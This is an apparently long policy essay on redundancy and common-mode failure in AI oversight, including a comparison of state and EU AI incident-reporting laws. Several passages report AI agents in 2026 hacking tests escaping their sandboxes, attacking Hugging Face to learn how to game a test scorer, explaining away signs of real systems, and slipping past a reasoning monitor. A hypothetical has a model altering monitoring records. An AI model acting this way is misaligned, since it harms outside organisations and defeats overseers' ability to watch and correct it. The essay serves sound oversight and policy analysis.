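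Suppose every pair of overseers is linked, and each link has a 2% chance of causing a misunderstanding during the review of a dangerous model. Going from three overseers to six raises the number of links from 3 to 15, and the average number of misunderstandings per review from 0.06 to 0.3. If each overseer independently misses 20% of dangerous models and all must approve, the same change lowers the share missed from 0.8% to less than 0.01%. The three extra overseers do more harm than good if more than about one misunderstanding in 30 is as bad as a miss.

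Nobody has measured either rate, and most possible links will never matter. If six overseers each deal only with the developer, there are 6 links instead of 21, but the developer then controls everything the overseers learn about one another's work.

### Fermi, Thule and the fence at Duluth

Engineers added zirconium plates to the bottom of the Fermi reactor's vessel in Michigan as protection in case fuel melted. In October 1966 a piece broke off and blocked coolant flow, and some of the fuel melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite this as an accident directly caused by a safety device. They also write that the accident permanently disabled the reactor, but its owners repaired it and ran it again from 1970 until 1972.

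The Fermi accident is good evidence that a safeguard can do harm, because a single loose safety part blocked the flow of coolant. It is weaker evidence that complexity makes accidents inevitable, since a better fastening might have prevented this one.

Sagan found more complicated cases in the history of American nuclear weapons. On the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to others at bases across the region, because commanders expected saboteurs to strike several bases just before a Soviet attack.

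The intruder at the fence was probably a bear. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so the pilots heard the signal to take off in their nuclear-armed interceptors instead of the sabotage warning. Because they knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, they assumed war had begun. An officer learned from Duluth that the alarm was a mistake and drove onto the runway to stop the aircraft.

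Three precautions had combined here. The guards raised the alarm at once, the connection passed it on to other bases, and the ban on drills meant the pilots could not dismiss the signal as practice. Each precaution was sensible on its own, and only the wiring had plainly gone wrong. Without the precautions, the wiring fault might have stayed harmless for years.

The second case concerns a backup for the radar station at Thule, Greenland, which scanned for missiles coming over the Arctic. If the station went silent, commanders would not know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications line had broken. They therefore kept a B-52 bomber flying nearby so that its crew could check on the station and report back. The bomber was also part of the airborne force that the United States kept ready for war, so it carried four hydrogen bombs.

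On January 21, 1968, cushions near a heating vent caught fire aboard the bomber. The crew could not put the fire out and abandoned the aircraft. One of the seven men died. The bomber crashed on sea ice a few miles from the base. Conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Sagan worried that commanders could have mistaken a slightly different crash for a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the station and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, which was there to check on the radar. Sensors near the base would have reported a nuclear blast. These three signals would have seemed independent, but the same crash would have caused them all.

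That accident did not happen. The interceptors never left the ground, and the bombs' design made a nuclear explosion in a crash unlikely. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Sagan's near misses could mean either that the United States was lucky or that its defences against accidents were robust. The Volk Field case fits both readings, because the officer did stop the aircraft with his car, but a car is not a safeguard anyone would want to rely on.

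Sagan did not blame incompetent commanders, who he wrote did better than anyone "should have reasonably expected". A passage from *The Limits of Safety*, reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, explains that political leaders wanted the weapons always ready for use and never involved in a serious accident. Meeting one demand makes the other harder to meet, much as with valves in series and in parallel. Another alarm that can launch aircraft makes them more likely to take off in a real attack, but also more likely to take off on a false alarm, such as one set off by a bear.

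### Safety tests that did harm in 2026

Testers assess how dangerous a new AI model's hacking abilities are by asking it to break into a practice target. They usually switch off the model's safeguards first, so safety depends heavily on isolating the test from real systems. In 2026 that isolation failed in several tests run by different organizations.

The largest failure happened at OpenAI in July. About 1,200 AI agents in a hacking test found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers only part of the incident.

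The agents had already found a way to produce the answers to the test, but they believed its automatic scorer also checked how they got them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never set up this check. Someone listing the ways an exam scorer could fail would be unlikely to include an attack on another company.

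OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers who were running the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and that Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

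That disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. By September it had found four incidents, the earliest from January, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during Irregular's tests. Anthropic discovered the first three incidents before the two victims it first managed to reach had noticed anything.

An incident also occurred at Britain's AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, in which Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and ordinary internal use. Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal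 Tests* (2026). Some of the sites belonged to the US government, and IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) links the disclosure to a White House directive that AI companies secure their systems.

Anthropic's July search of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but evaluators run many tests. If incidents occurred at random at that rate, a batch of 5,000 runs would have a 19% chance of including at least one. The actual incidents were more clustered, with four of the six coming from the same test.

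The tests may still have been worth running despite the harm. Without them, developers would know less about what their models could do before release, and the same abilities might have come to light in a worse way. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior it reported in July. So the danger came partly from the test conditions, where testers can most easily reduce it.

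### Who was responsible for isolation

Irregular built the tests in the four Claude incidents, and Anthropic's instructions to the models wrongly stated that they were offline. Anthropic blames the error on a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. It says either company could have caught the open connection by checking the setup beforehand or reading the records more thoroughly.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* agrees that the access was unintentional in these tests, but says some tests need a controlled internet connection to be realistic. That makes confusion more likely, because an open connection is a fault in some tests and necessary in others. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions and agree on them with its customers.

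Neither company specified in its account which of them was responsible for confirming, before each run, that the test was sealed. Divided responsibility therefore seems to have played a part. Social shirking is harder to establish, because both companies may simply have misunderstood how the test worked.

Anthropic's earlier security work may help explain how the gap arose. From April the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and tightened the isolation of its own computers. Anthropic admits that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The tests lay on the boundary between two organizations, and a company securing its own systems can easily stop at that boundary. Anthropic says it is now approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. The same remedy worked for Srinivasan's teams of AI agents when one coder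 became responsible for the whole program.

But isolation can fail even when responsibility isn't divided, as it did when OpenAI ran and monitored its own test. The British institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the failure there was in keeping the model's actions within bounds.

| Tests | Who built or ran them | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | OpenAI | Unintended |
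| Four Claude incidents, from January | Irregular, for Anthropic | Unintended |
| British institute's test of Mythos 5 | The institute | Deliberate |

The models' own conduct was another layer of protection, and it also failed. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but in September it withdrew part of that judgment. Its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

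The same bad reasoning could also defeat another safety layer. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterward and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to conclude that everything was simulated. This is a common-mode failure between the model and its overseer. A separate monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior.

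### Organizations that use redundancy well

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and credited redundancy for their good safety records. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft, and the officer in charge of flight operations oversees them. Even the most junior sailor can call off a landing.

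If these researchers are right, the problem with an extra overseer is how people organize the work, and good organization can solve it. The carrier's crew have overlapping duties, as the AWACS crew over Iraq did, but they practise together and know what each person is supposed to check.

Leveson and colleagues question this evidence because the researchers started from organizations with good records. We can't tell from those organizations alone whether redundancy caused the good records, because less safe ones might have had just as much of it. Dulac and colleagues also object to Roberts's definition, under which an organization is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any hazardous organization that is still open could meet that definition. They add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities.

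Another objection is that Perrow was writing about a different kind of organization. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. Carriers in peacetime can delay a landing or send an aircraft elsewhere. Leveson and colleagues conclude that these systems are loosely coupled, and that their good records therefore don't refute Perrow.

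Redundancy works well when there is slack and the likely failures are separate human slips or broken parts. The sailor's power to stop a landing is also safe to share widely because it can only move the operation towards a safe state. A junior tester who can halt a hacking test but can't start one has the same kind of power. Giving this power to more people adds a few needless interruptions and very little danger.

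### Remedies other than another layer

Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's warning about redundancy, and mention Challenger's booster joints, where the failure of one seal led to the failure of its backup. But they reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They argue that he reached it by treating redundancy as the only way for engineers to make a system safer, which would mean that every safety measure adds parts and therefore complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard, use a less dangerous material, simplify a design, separate its parts, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. Leveson and colleagues consider redundancy among the least effective and most expensive approaches.

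Accident records give some support to Leveson and colleagues, who would classify particular designs instead of whole industries. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems and most manufacturing among the simpler ones. Yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash, while refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that his classification might be partly circular, because the known frequency of accidents could have influenced where he placed each industry.

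They also separate reliability from safety. They call a component reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable components can still be unsafe. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which engineers had expected. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both met their specifications, and a second identical computer would have shut off the engines too.

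Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that a model's scores on safety tests measure one component, while accidents depend on how the model, its users, its developer and other systems interact. They also consider accidents more foreseeable than Perrow does. They find that in past disasters, people often knew about the hazard beforehand but did not act, for organizational, political or economic reasons.

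The 2026 tests fit that description better than a strict version of Perrow's theory. An open internet connection is an obvious hazard in a hacking test, and someone could have checked for one before each run. Anthropic says it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment, so in that sense it had too little redundancy.

Its new rules for outside testers both remove hazards and add a safety layer. By default, a hacking test has no internet access beyond its connection to the model. Testers must confirm this before each evaluation, and should check that the task can be solved, since models are more likely to stray beyond the test when it can't. The instructions must specify what the model may not do, not just that it is offline. The added layer is a live monitor, which will have faults of its own. If it stops too many harmless runs, testers will have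 a reason to weaken it.

However, Irregular argues that a test sealed off from the internet may understate what a model can help attackers do, because real attackers use the internet. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between a small chance of harming an outsider and a larger chance of missing a danger. It could allow internet access only in the few tests that need it, and have a person watch those.

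Sometimes the right way to fix a harmful safeguard is to add redundancy. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that could push the aircraft's nose down to stop it from rising too far. The software relied on one sensor, and false readings led it to force two airliners into fatal dives, in 2018 and 2019. Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for suppressing much of the safety work on the system, and note that Boeing had not told pilots about important differences from an earlier version. Boeing's fix included making the software compare two sensors.

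### Whether AI oversight is tightly coupled

The decision to release a model is loosely coupled, at least in principle, because a developer can wait and an unreleased model is usually safer than a released one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents. When overseers disagree about a release, they can take a few weeks to find out why, and an extra overseer is unlikely to start a chain of failures that nobody can stop.

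A running test can be much more tightly coupled. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined the attack within days, before the company noticed what they were doing. The runs in the Claude incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. That was enough slack for a person to end them, but nobody was watching closely enough to know that they should. Irregular explains that such problems are hard to spot because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity even when it is going well, and because the incidents usually began hundreds of steps into a run.

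| Part of the process | How fast a failure can spread | What can stop it | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a release | Days to months | Waiting | Loose |
| Running a hacking test that can reach real systems | Minutes to days | Ending the run, if someone notices | Tight |
| Serving a released model from the developer's computers | Hours to days | Withdrawing or changing the model | In between |
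| Publishing a model's parameters | Hours | Nothing, once others have copies | Tight |

Perrow's warning therefore applies most to overseers that run live tests or hold copies of a model, and least to those that read evidence and give an opinion. A legislature that wants another check could choose the second kind without adding many dangerous connections. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gave few details of how it had fixed its environments, so a body that inspected such repairs might be more useful than another company running similar tests.

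Deadlines can make loosely coupled parts of the system tightly coupled. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. If a developer sets a release date 30 days away and three overseers test one after another, each can have 10 days. With six overseers, each has five days, and a delay by the first could leave the last with almost no time. Adding overseers without moving the date uses up the spare time that would let them correct one another's mistakes. Pausing tests has the same weakness, because it makes people safer only if the release waits until the tests resume.

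## Map gaps, conflicts and duplicate demands between AI laws

New laws can add overseers and deadlines too. From January 2027, a company that builds one of the most advanced AI models may have to report the same incident to officials in three American states and in the European Union.

Duplicates, conflicts and gaps between AI laws need different remedies, though people often complain about them all as "overlap". Two laws duplicate each other when they demand the same thing, and a shared form may be enough to deal with that. They conflict when no developer can meet both demands at once, and a legislature or court then has to decide which demand gives way. A gap is a danger that none of the laws cover, and it stays open until somebody takes charge of it. A reform that simply cuts overlap would remove duplicates but leave the gaps.

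### Four sets of rules side by side

A comparison should start from one developer and one model, because a law that doesn't apply to that developer adds no check. For each law, we need to know what the developer must file, how soon it must report an incident, who gets the report, and whether an outsider must verify any of it.

The table below compares four regimes. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's law. New York rewrote its RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois followed with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In Europe, the AI Act sets duties, and developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting them.

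| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What they must publish or file | A safety framework; a report on each new model; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every year | Under the code, a safety and security report before a model goes on the market |
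| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and other limits for other harms |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Depends on the kind of harm |
| Who gets incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
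| Outside audit | No | No | Every year | No yearly audit of compliance, but the code calls for outside evaluation of some models |
| Start | In force | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later | In force |

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* is the source for the European deadlines, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) is the source for the duty to report before marketing a model.

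Lawyers disagree about how well the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and argues that together they amount to a national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. Each description is right about some of the provisions. The states copied one another's thresholds and definitions almost word for word, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives California's and New York's laws identical scopes apart from a few qualifiers. But the reporting deadlines, recipients and audits differ. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's 72-hour deadline is one of its main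 departures from California's law, even after Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought the two closer.

### One incident, hour by hour

A table of laws doesn't show how they work together, so it helps to run an incident through it. The three states share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
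- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in a test meant to provoke this.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, the same threshold the FRONTIER Act uses. It must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack, or escape from its developer's control.

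Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a large developer notice that one of its models has altered the records that their monitoring software reads. By 3 p.m. they have confirmed that the model did this to avoid interruption and concluded that it makes a catastrophe materially more likely. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday they find that the model has also broken into a power company's control system and could cut off a hospital's electricity. The developer sells the model in all three states and in Europe.

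| Hours since the first sign | Day | What happens, or the latest time to report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday, March 1 | Engineers notice the altered records |
| 6 | Monday | They confirm the deception, and the state deadlines start to run |
| 30 | Tuesday | They discover the break-in and the danger to patients |
| 54 | Wednesday | A suitable authority, such as the police, under all three state laws |
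| 78 | Thursday | New York's AI office, and the Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general |
| 150 | Sunday | The EU's AI Office, if the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 366 | Tuesday, March 16 | California's Office of Emergency Services |

Six bodies would be told of the incident. California, where several of the leading developers are based, could be told last, 12 days after New York and Illinois. The laws don't require the developer to tell all six on Wednesday, though it is free to and might well do so.

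The 24-hour warning is worded the same in all three states and requires the developer to tell "an authority" that suits the incident, so one call to the right police force or emergency service could satisfy all three. But that authority needn't have any expertise in AI. In the example, the police could have the case for a day before any of the specialist offices heard about it.

If the model had already caused a serious and irreversible disruption of the power grid, the European code would allow two days instead of five, and the report would be due on Thursday, along with those to New York and Illinois.

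If the developer's lawyers instead decide on Monday afternoon that the deception doesn't show a *materially* greater catastrophic risk, the developer doesn't have to report it to any of the three states. Tuesday's discovery might not change that, because the 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, and a break-in that hasn't yet hurt anyone doesn't clearly qualify on its own. Under these laws, the developer could stay silent about the hospital until a patient was harmed, although other laws might require a warning.

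This is a common-mode failure, because the seemingly separate checks in New York, Illinois and California all depend on the same person applying the same sentence. One mistaken reading would keep the incident from all three states.

### Incidents outside every state's definition

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for the definition of a critical safety incident. A model's break-in at another company doesn't qualify in itself, however many agents take part. Without an injury or a loss on the scale of $1 billion, the attack would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. They were mainly trying to fool the test's scorer. Lawyers could disagree about whether a scorer is a form of monitoring or only marks a test, and about whether a hacking test is one "designed to elicit this behavior".

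*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that most of the agents in that attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. Narayan adds that developers often use more advanced models internally than they offer the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The state laws require much less reporting on these models. A developer must publish a report when it makes a new model available to others, but for internal use it only has to send officials a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months. An assessment completed the day after one summary might not reach officials until the next.

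Theft is another gap, because no state would require an incident report if a rival government copied a model's parameters and nobody was hurt. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows that California defines a "critical safety incident" more broadly in its whistleblower protections, which count access that leads only to a loss of property. An employee and an employer reading different California statutes could therefore disagree in good faith about whether an incident had happened. Theft of a model would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, so officials in Brussels could learn of it within five days even if California's officials never do.

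The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that frontier model developers' duty to report incidents under the Act depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. It says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in Ruby, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. That is plausible, but a developer with a clear duty might also stay silent.

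The Commission has done more to explain how to report serious incidents than when a report is required. It published a reporting form on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident explicitly left out the reporting duty for frontier models. The guidance covered a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine.

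Another gap concerns smaller developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold must report incidents. But the penalty sections of New York's and Illinois's laws apply to *large* developers that fail to report, so they set no fine for a smaller company that does not report.

Singer and colleagues write that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The obvious remedy is a definition that includes near misses, such as a break-in by a model or a theft that injures nobody. If even one state adopted it, some official would hear of these cases. But developers would have another definition to learn, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope, though they can look small, have been serious obstacles to legislation. Using the same definition in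 all three offices would save developers work, but all three could then miss any incident it leaves out.

### Duplicates that one document can satisfy

All three states require a large developer to write a safety framework on the same ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft, and uses outside assessors. New York requires the developer to describe these "in detail", so a framework that satisfies New York should also satisfy the other two. This makes the framework the least wasteful duplicate, although it is the longest of the required documents. Each state also accepts a system card in place of a separate report on a new model. Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries of the risk assessments, which may help the other two states as well.

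Reports to officials are harder to combine. A large developer would send summaries of internal risks to three offices and ownership statements to two. New York and Illinois both specify that their duties add to those under other laws, so reporting to one state doesn't satisfy the duty to report to another.

The states could fix much of this without giving up any oversight. All three plan to ask for the same facts about an incident: its date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They could agree on one form and one place to send it, with each office still getting its own copy. That would be better than removing recipients, because removing them saves the developer little work once the report is written and leaves fewer people to read it.

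Illinois has already prevented some future duplicate demands by letting only the state regulate frontier models. Chicago can't add its own reporting rule, but it also can't close a gap that the state has missed.

### Conflicts that a developer can't resolve by doing more

Different reporting deadlines don't conflict, because a developer that reports within 72 hours also meets a 15-day limit. More generally, if a developer can comply with every law by following the strictest rule, the problem is the cost of compliance rather than a conflict between the laws.

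Secrecy could produce a conflict that fails this test. All three states let a developer black out parts of published documents to protect national security or obey federal law, but the separate section on incident reports has no such clause. If federal officials classified the details of an incident and forbade the developer to reveal them, a state could still demand a description within 72 hours. Federal law would normally prevail, but the developer might need a court to confirm it, and a court is unlikely to rule in that time. A short clause exempting classified facts, but requiring the developer to say that it had withheld something, would avoid the problem.

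The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic looks like a deeper conflict. The Pentagon has treated Anthropic's influence over its own models as a security risk, while safety laws call for developers to manage their models' risks. A developer seemingly can't satisfy both a customer that wants it to give up control of its models and a regulator that wants it to keep that control.

The state laws don't go quite that far. They require a large developer to have a framework and follow it, but they don't require it to keep control of every copy of a model, and their definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. A developer could therefore give up influence over the military's copy and still comply. But if its framework promised to monitor all uses or to withdraw any dangerous model, New York and Illinois could fine it for breaking that promise. It could still change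 the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. This leaves a strong tension between two parts of government, which a developer can reduce by promising less. That may be worse for safety than an open conflict, because no court would have to consider it.

### How one federal standard could satisfy three states

Each state law has an interoperability clause, which lets a developer meet some state duties by meeting a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains the steps. A state agency first names a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard. From then on, complying with that standard counts as complying with the state rule, and breaching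 it violates state law.

Congress hasn't passed a law of this kind, so the clauses are mainly preparation. But they may also help state laws survive in court. A court can hold that a federal law displaces a state law even if Congress never said so, and Morrison Foerster thinks this is less likely when the state law already makes room for federal rules.

The California and New York clauses apply only to incident reports. The Illinois clause would also let a developer satisfy the duties on frameworks and audits by meeting a federal standard, but as Wilson Sonsini notes, the standard would have to match those duties too. That would make the Illinois clause harder to use, because a federal rule that dealt only with incident reports could qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

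In the earlier example, the developer had to send its incident report to four state bodies, one each in California and New York and two in Illinois. A new federal duty to report would add a fifth recipient. If the federal rule covered only incidents, California could accept it in place of its own, which would bring the total back to four. New York would still get a copy, because its law requires the developer to send one at the same time as it reports to federal officials, and both Illinois bodies would still need theirs. Only a broader federal law, with audits that Illinois accepted, would reduce the total to two, the federal office and New York.

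When fewer offices receive a report, they are also more likely to all miss its importance. If each office independently misses the importance of 20% of the important reports it receives, the earlier calculation for extra checkers gives the share that every office would miss. That share is 0.8% with three state offices (counting the two Illinois bodies as one), 4% with a federal office and New York, and 20% with a federal office alone.

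Sending New York a copy takes the developer little paperwork, and in this illustration it prevents four fifths of the misses that would occur with a federal office alone. California's law, by contrast, lets a federal rule qualify even if it doesn't require developers to send California anything. The state could still punish a developer that broke the federal rule, but it might not find out about the violation.

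Another weakness is that the states judge a federal standard by its requirements and intended purpose, and don't have to check whether the federal office has enough staff to read the reports. A strict rule would still qualify if that office shrank. California and New York must withdraw their approval if the federal rule stops meeting their conditions, and Illinois must update its guidance, but poor enforcement wouldn't necessarily lead to either step.

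A state could guard against this by asking for a copy of every report, as New York does, and by approving a federal standard for a fixed period. Before renewing its approval, the state could ask how many reports the federal office received and what the office did about them.

### Letting the states share what they know

In the example, California could wait until March 16 for facts that New York had on March 4. Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The platform is a natural choice because New York's AI office is part of the state's financial regulator.

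The proposal needs no new law because New York's statute lets the office pass reports to "other governmental entities" at its own discretion. Illinois and California allow their officials a shorter list of recipients. California's codified text in CounselStack lists the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", and it is less clear that this includes an office in another state. New York could therefore send reports to California more easily than California could send them to New York.

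Sharing reports would also help the public count incidents. Each state must publish yearly figures with names and details removed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists California's first report as due on January 1, 2027. New York's is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. If each state reported two incidents for the same year, readers couldn't tell whether there had been two incidents in the country, six, or some number in between. If the states gave each incident a common reference number when they shared the report, they could publish a single total.

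The main objection to sharing reports is security. A report might describe how a model escaped its controls, and each new recipient could leak it. New York exempts the reports it forwards from its own public-records law, but it can't change the records law of the state that receives them. Before sharing anything sensitive, the states should settle whether the receiving state would have to release it. In some cases, a short notice that an incident has occurred may be enough.

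Sharing could also lead each office to rely on the others to do the close reading. The offices could avoid this by making one of them responsible for each incident, perhaps the one in the state where the developer is headquartered, and having it send its conclusions to the others.

### Whether the overlap is worth its cost

Critics of overlapping laws argue that the people who fill in forms could be making models safer instead, while supporters argue that one regulator will catch what another misses. The laws contain some evidence on both arguments.

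Most of the cost falls on companies that can afford it, because the duties to write a framework, summarize internal risks and pay for an audit apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But New York and Illinois both charge large developers to fund their oversight offices, so developers pay for each new overseer even if they never have an incident.

Staff time may be a larger burden than money. Suppose it takes 40 hours to establish the facts of an incident and write the first report, and five hours to adapt it for each of four more offices. The total is 60 hours, which isn't much after a serious event. If all five offices then ask their own questions, and each set takes 30 hours to answer, the total rises to 210. Most of those hours would come from the engineers who understand the incident, in the same week they are trying to contain it. Complaints about duplication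 are therefore stronger when they concern follow-up questions during an emergency than when they concern copies of a finished document. The offices could reduce the burden by asking their first questions jointly.

Overlap modestly increases deterrence. New York and Illinois can each fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report, so silence about one incident could cost up to $2 million. That is 0.4% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, which is unlikely to sway a developer with strong reasons to keep quiet.

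How much the extra offices help depends on why incidents are missed. Suppose developers fail to report 30% of important incidents, and each office independently overlooks 20% of those reported to it. One office would then leave 44% of all important incidents without a response, and three offices would leave 30.6%. Adding more offices would barely lower that figure, because the offices never receive reports of the other 30%.

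Suppose an outside auditor found enough hidden incidents to cut the unreported share from 30% to 15%. A single office would then miss 32% of incidents, about as many as three offices without an auditor, and three offices would miss 15.7%. This favours the Illinois audit over a requirement to send the same reports to another state, because an auditor can look at the developer's own records. Danish companies paid more for two financial auditors without any detectable gain in quality, which is a reason to doubt that each state needs its own auditor.

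The Illinois audit might not find hidden incidents, however. The law requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which covers frameworks and published reports, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would probably examine how a developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework has to cover that, but might not check whether the developer had reported each one. Yet under the interoperability clause, a federal standard qualifies in Illinois only if it includes an audit of incident reporting. The legislature could remove the doubt by extending the state's own audit to the section on incident reporting before the first audits are due in 2028.

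Illinois officials also receive limited information. The auditor can see the developer's documents in full, but the developer sends officials a redacted copy of the audit report, and they get a redacted version even when they ask for access. If the redactions cover the auditor's main concern, officials depend on the auditor having described it somewhere else.

Another argument for leaving the state laws somewhat different is that states can try a variety of approaches. CSIS describes them as laboratories, which is close to Landau's case for running rival strategies side by side. Three nearly identical laws make a poor experiment, but their reporting deadlines differ. Once New York and California have both received reports of the same incidents, officials could compare what developers knew at New York's 72-hour deadline with what they knew at California's 15-day deadline. If the early reports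 were mostly guesses, New York might be requiring paperwork of little use just when developers are busiest with the incident. California's limit would be hard to defend if the early reports contained enough to warn a hospital or another developer.

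## Ask whether added safeguards invite greater risk

If a developer takes more risks because it knows officials are reading its reports, the public may be no safer even when the officials read every report on time. Sagan calls this overcompensation. It differs from shirking because the checkers may work as hard as ever while the party they protect or oversee behaves more dangerously.

A developer can shirk as a checker and take more risk as the party being overseen, because it tests its own models and also decides what to build and when to release it. It does both at once if it cuts its own testing because outsiders will test. If it tests as carefully as before but attempts a more dangerous model, it is only taking more risk, and measuring the testers' effort would not reveal this.

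*With safety and security, more can be less* gives the example of a machine with a second device to detect when it has gone too far. People go past the first limit because they expect the second device to catch any problem, so the second device stops being a backup. Suppose each detector fails 1% of the time. If operators with one detector reach the limit 10 times a year, the machine would overrun about once in ten years. If operators with two detectors ignore the first and reach the second limit 100 times a year, the machine would overrun about once a year.

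Drawing on Perrow's work, Sagan similarly warned that managers may respond to redundancy by running a system faster, and so less safely. The extra speed can be worth some risk because people value it, as when better brakes let traffic move faster. The risk is harder to defend when it falls on people who don't benefit from the speed, or when the safeguard is weaker than it looks.

### How much extra risk cancels a safeguard

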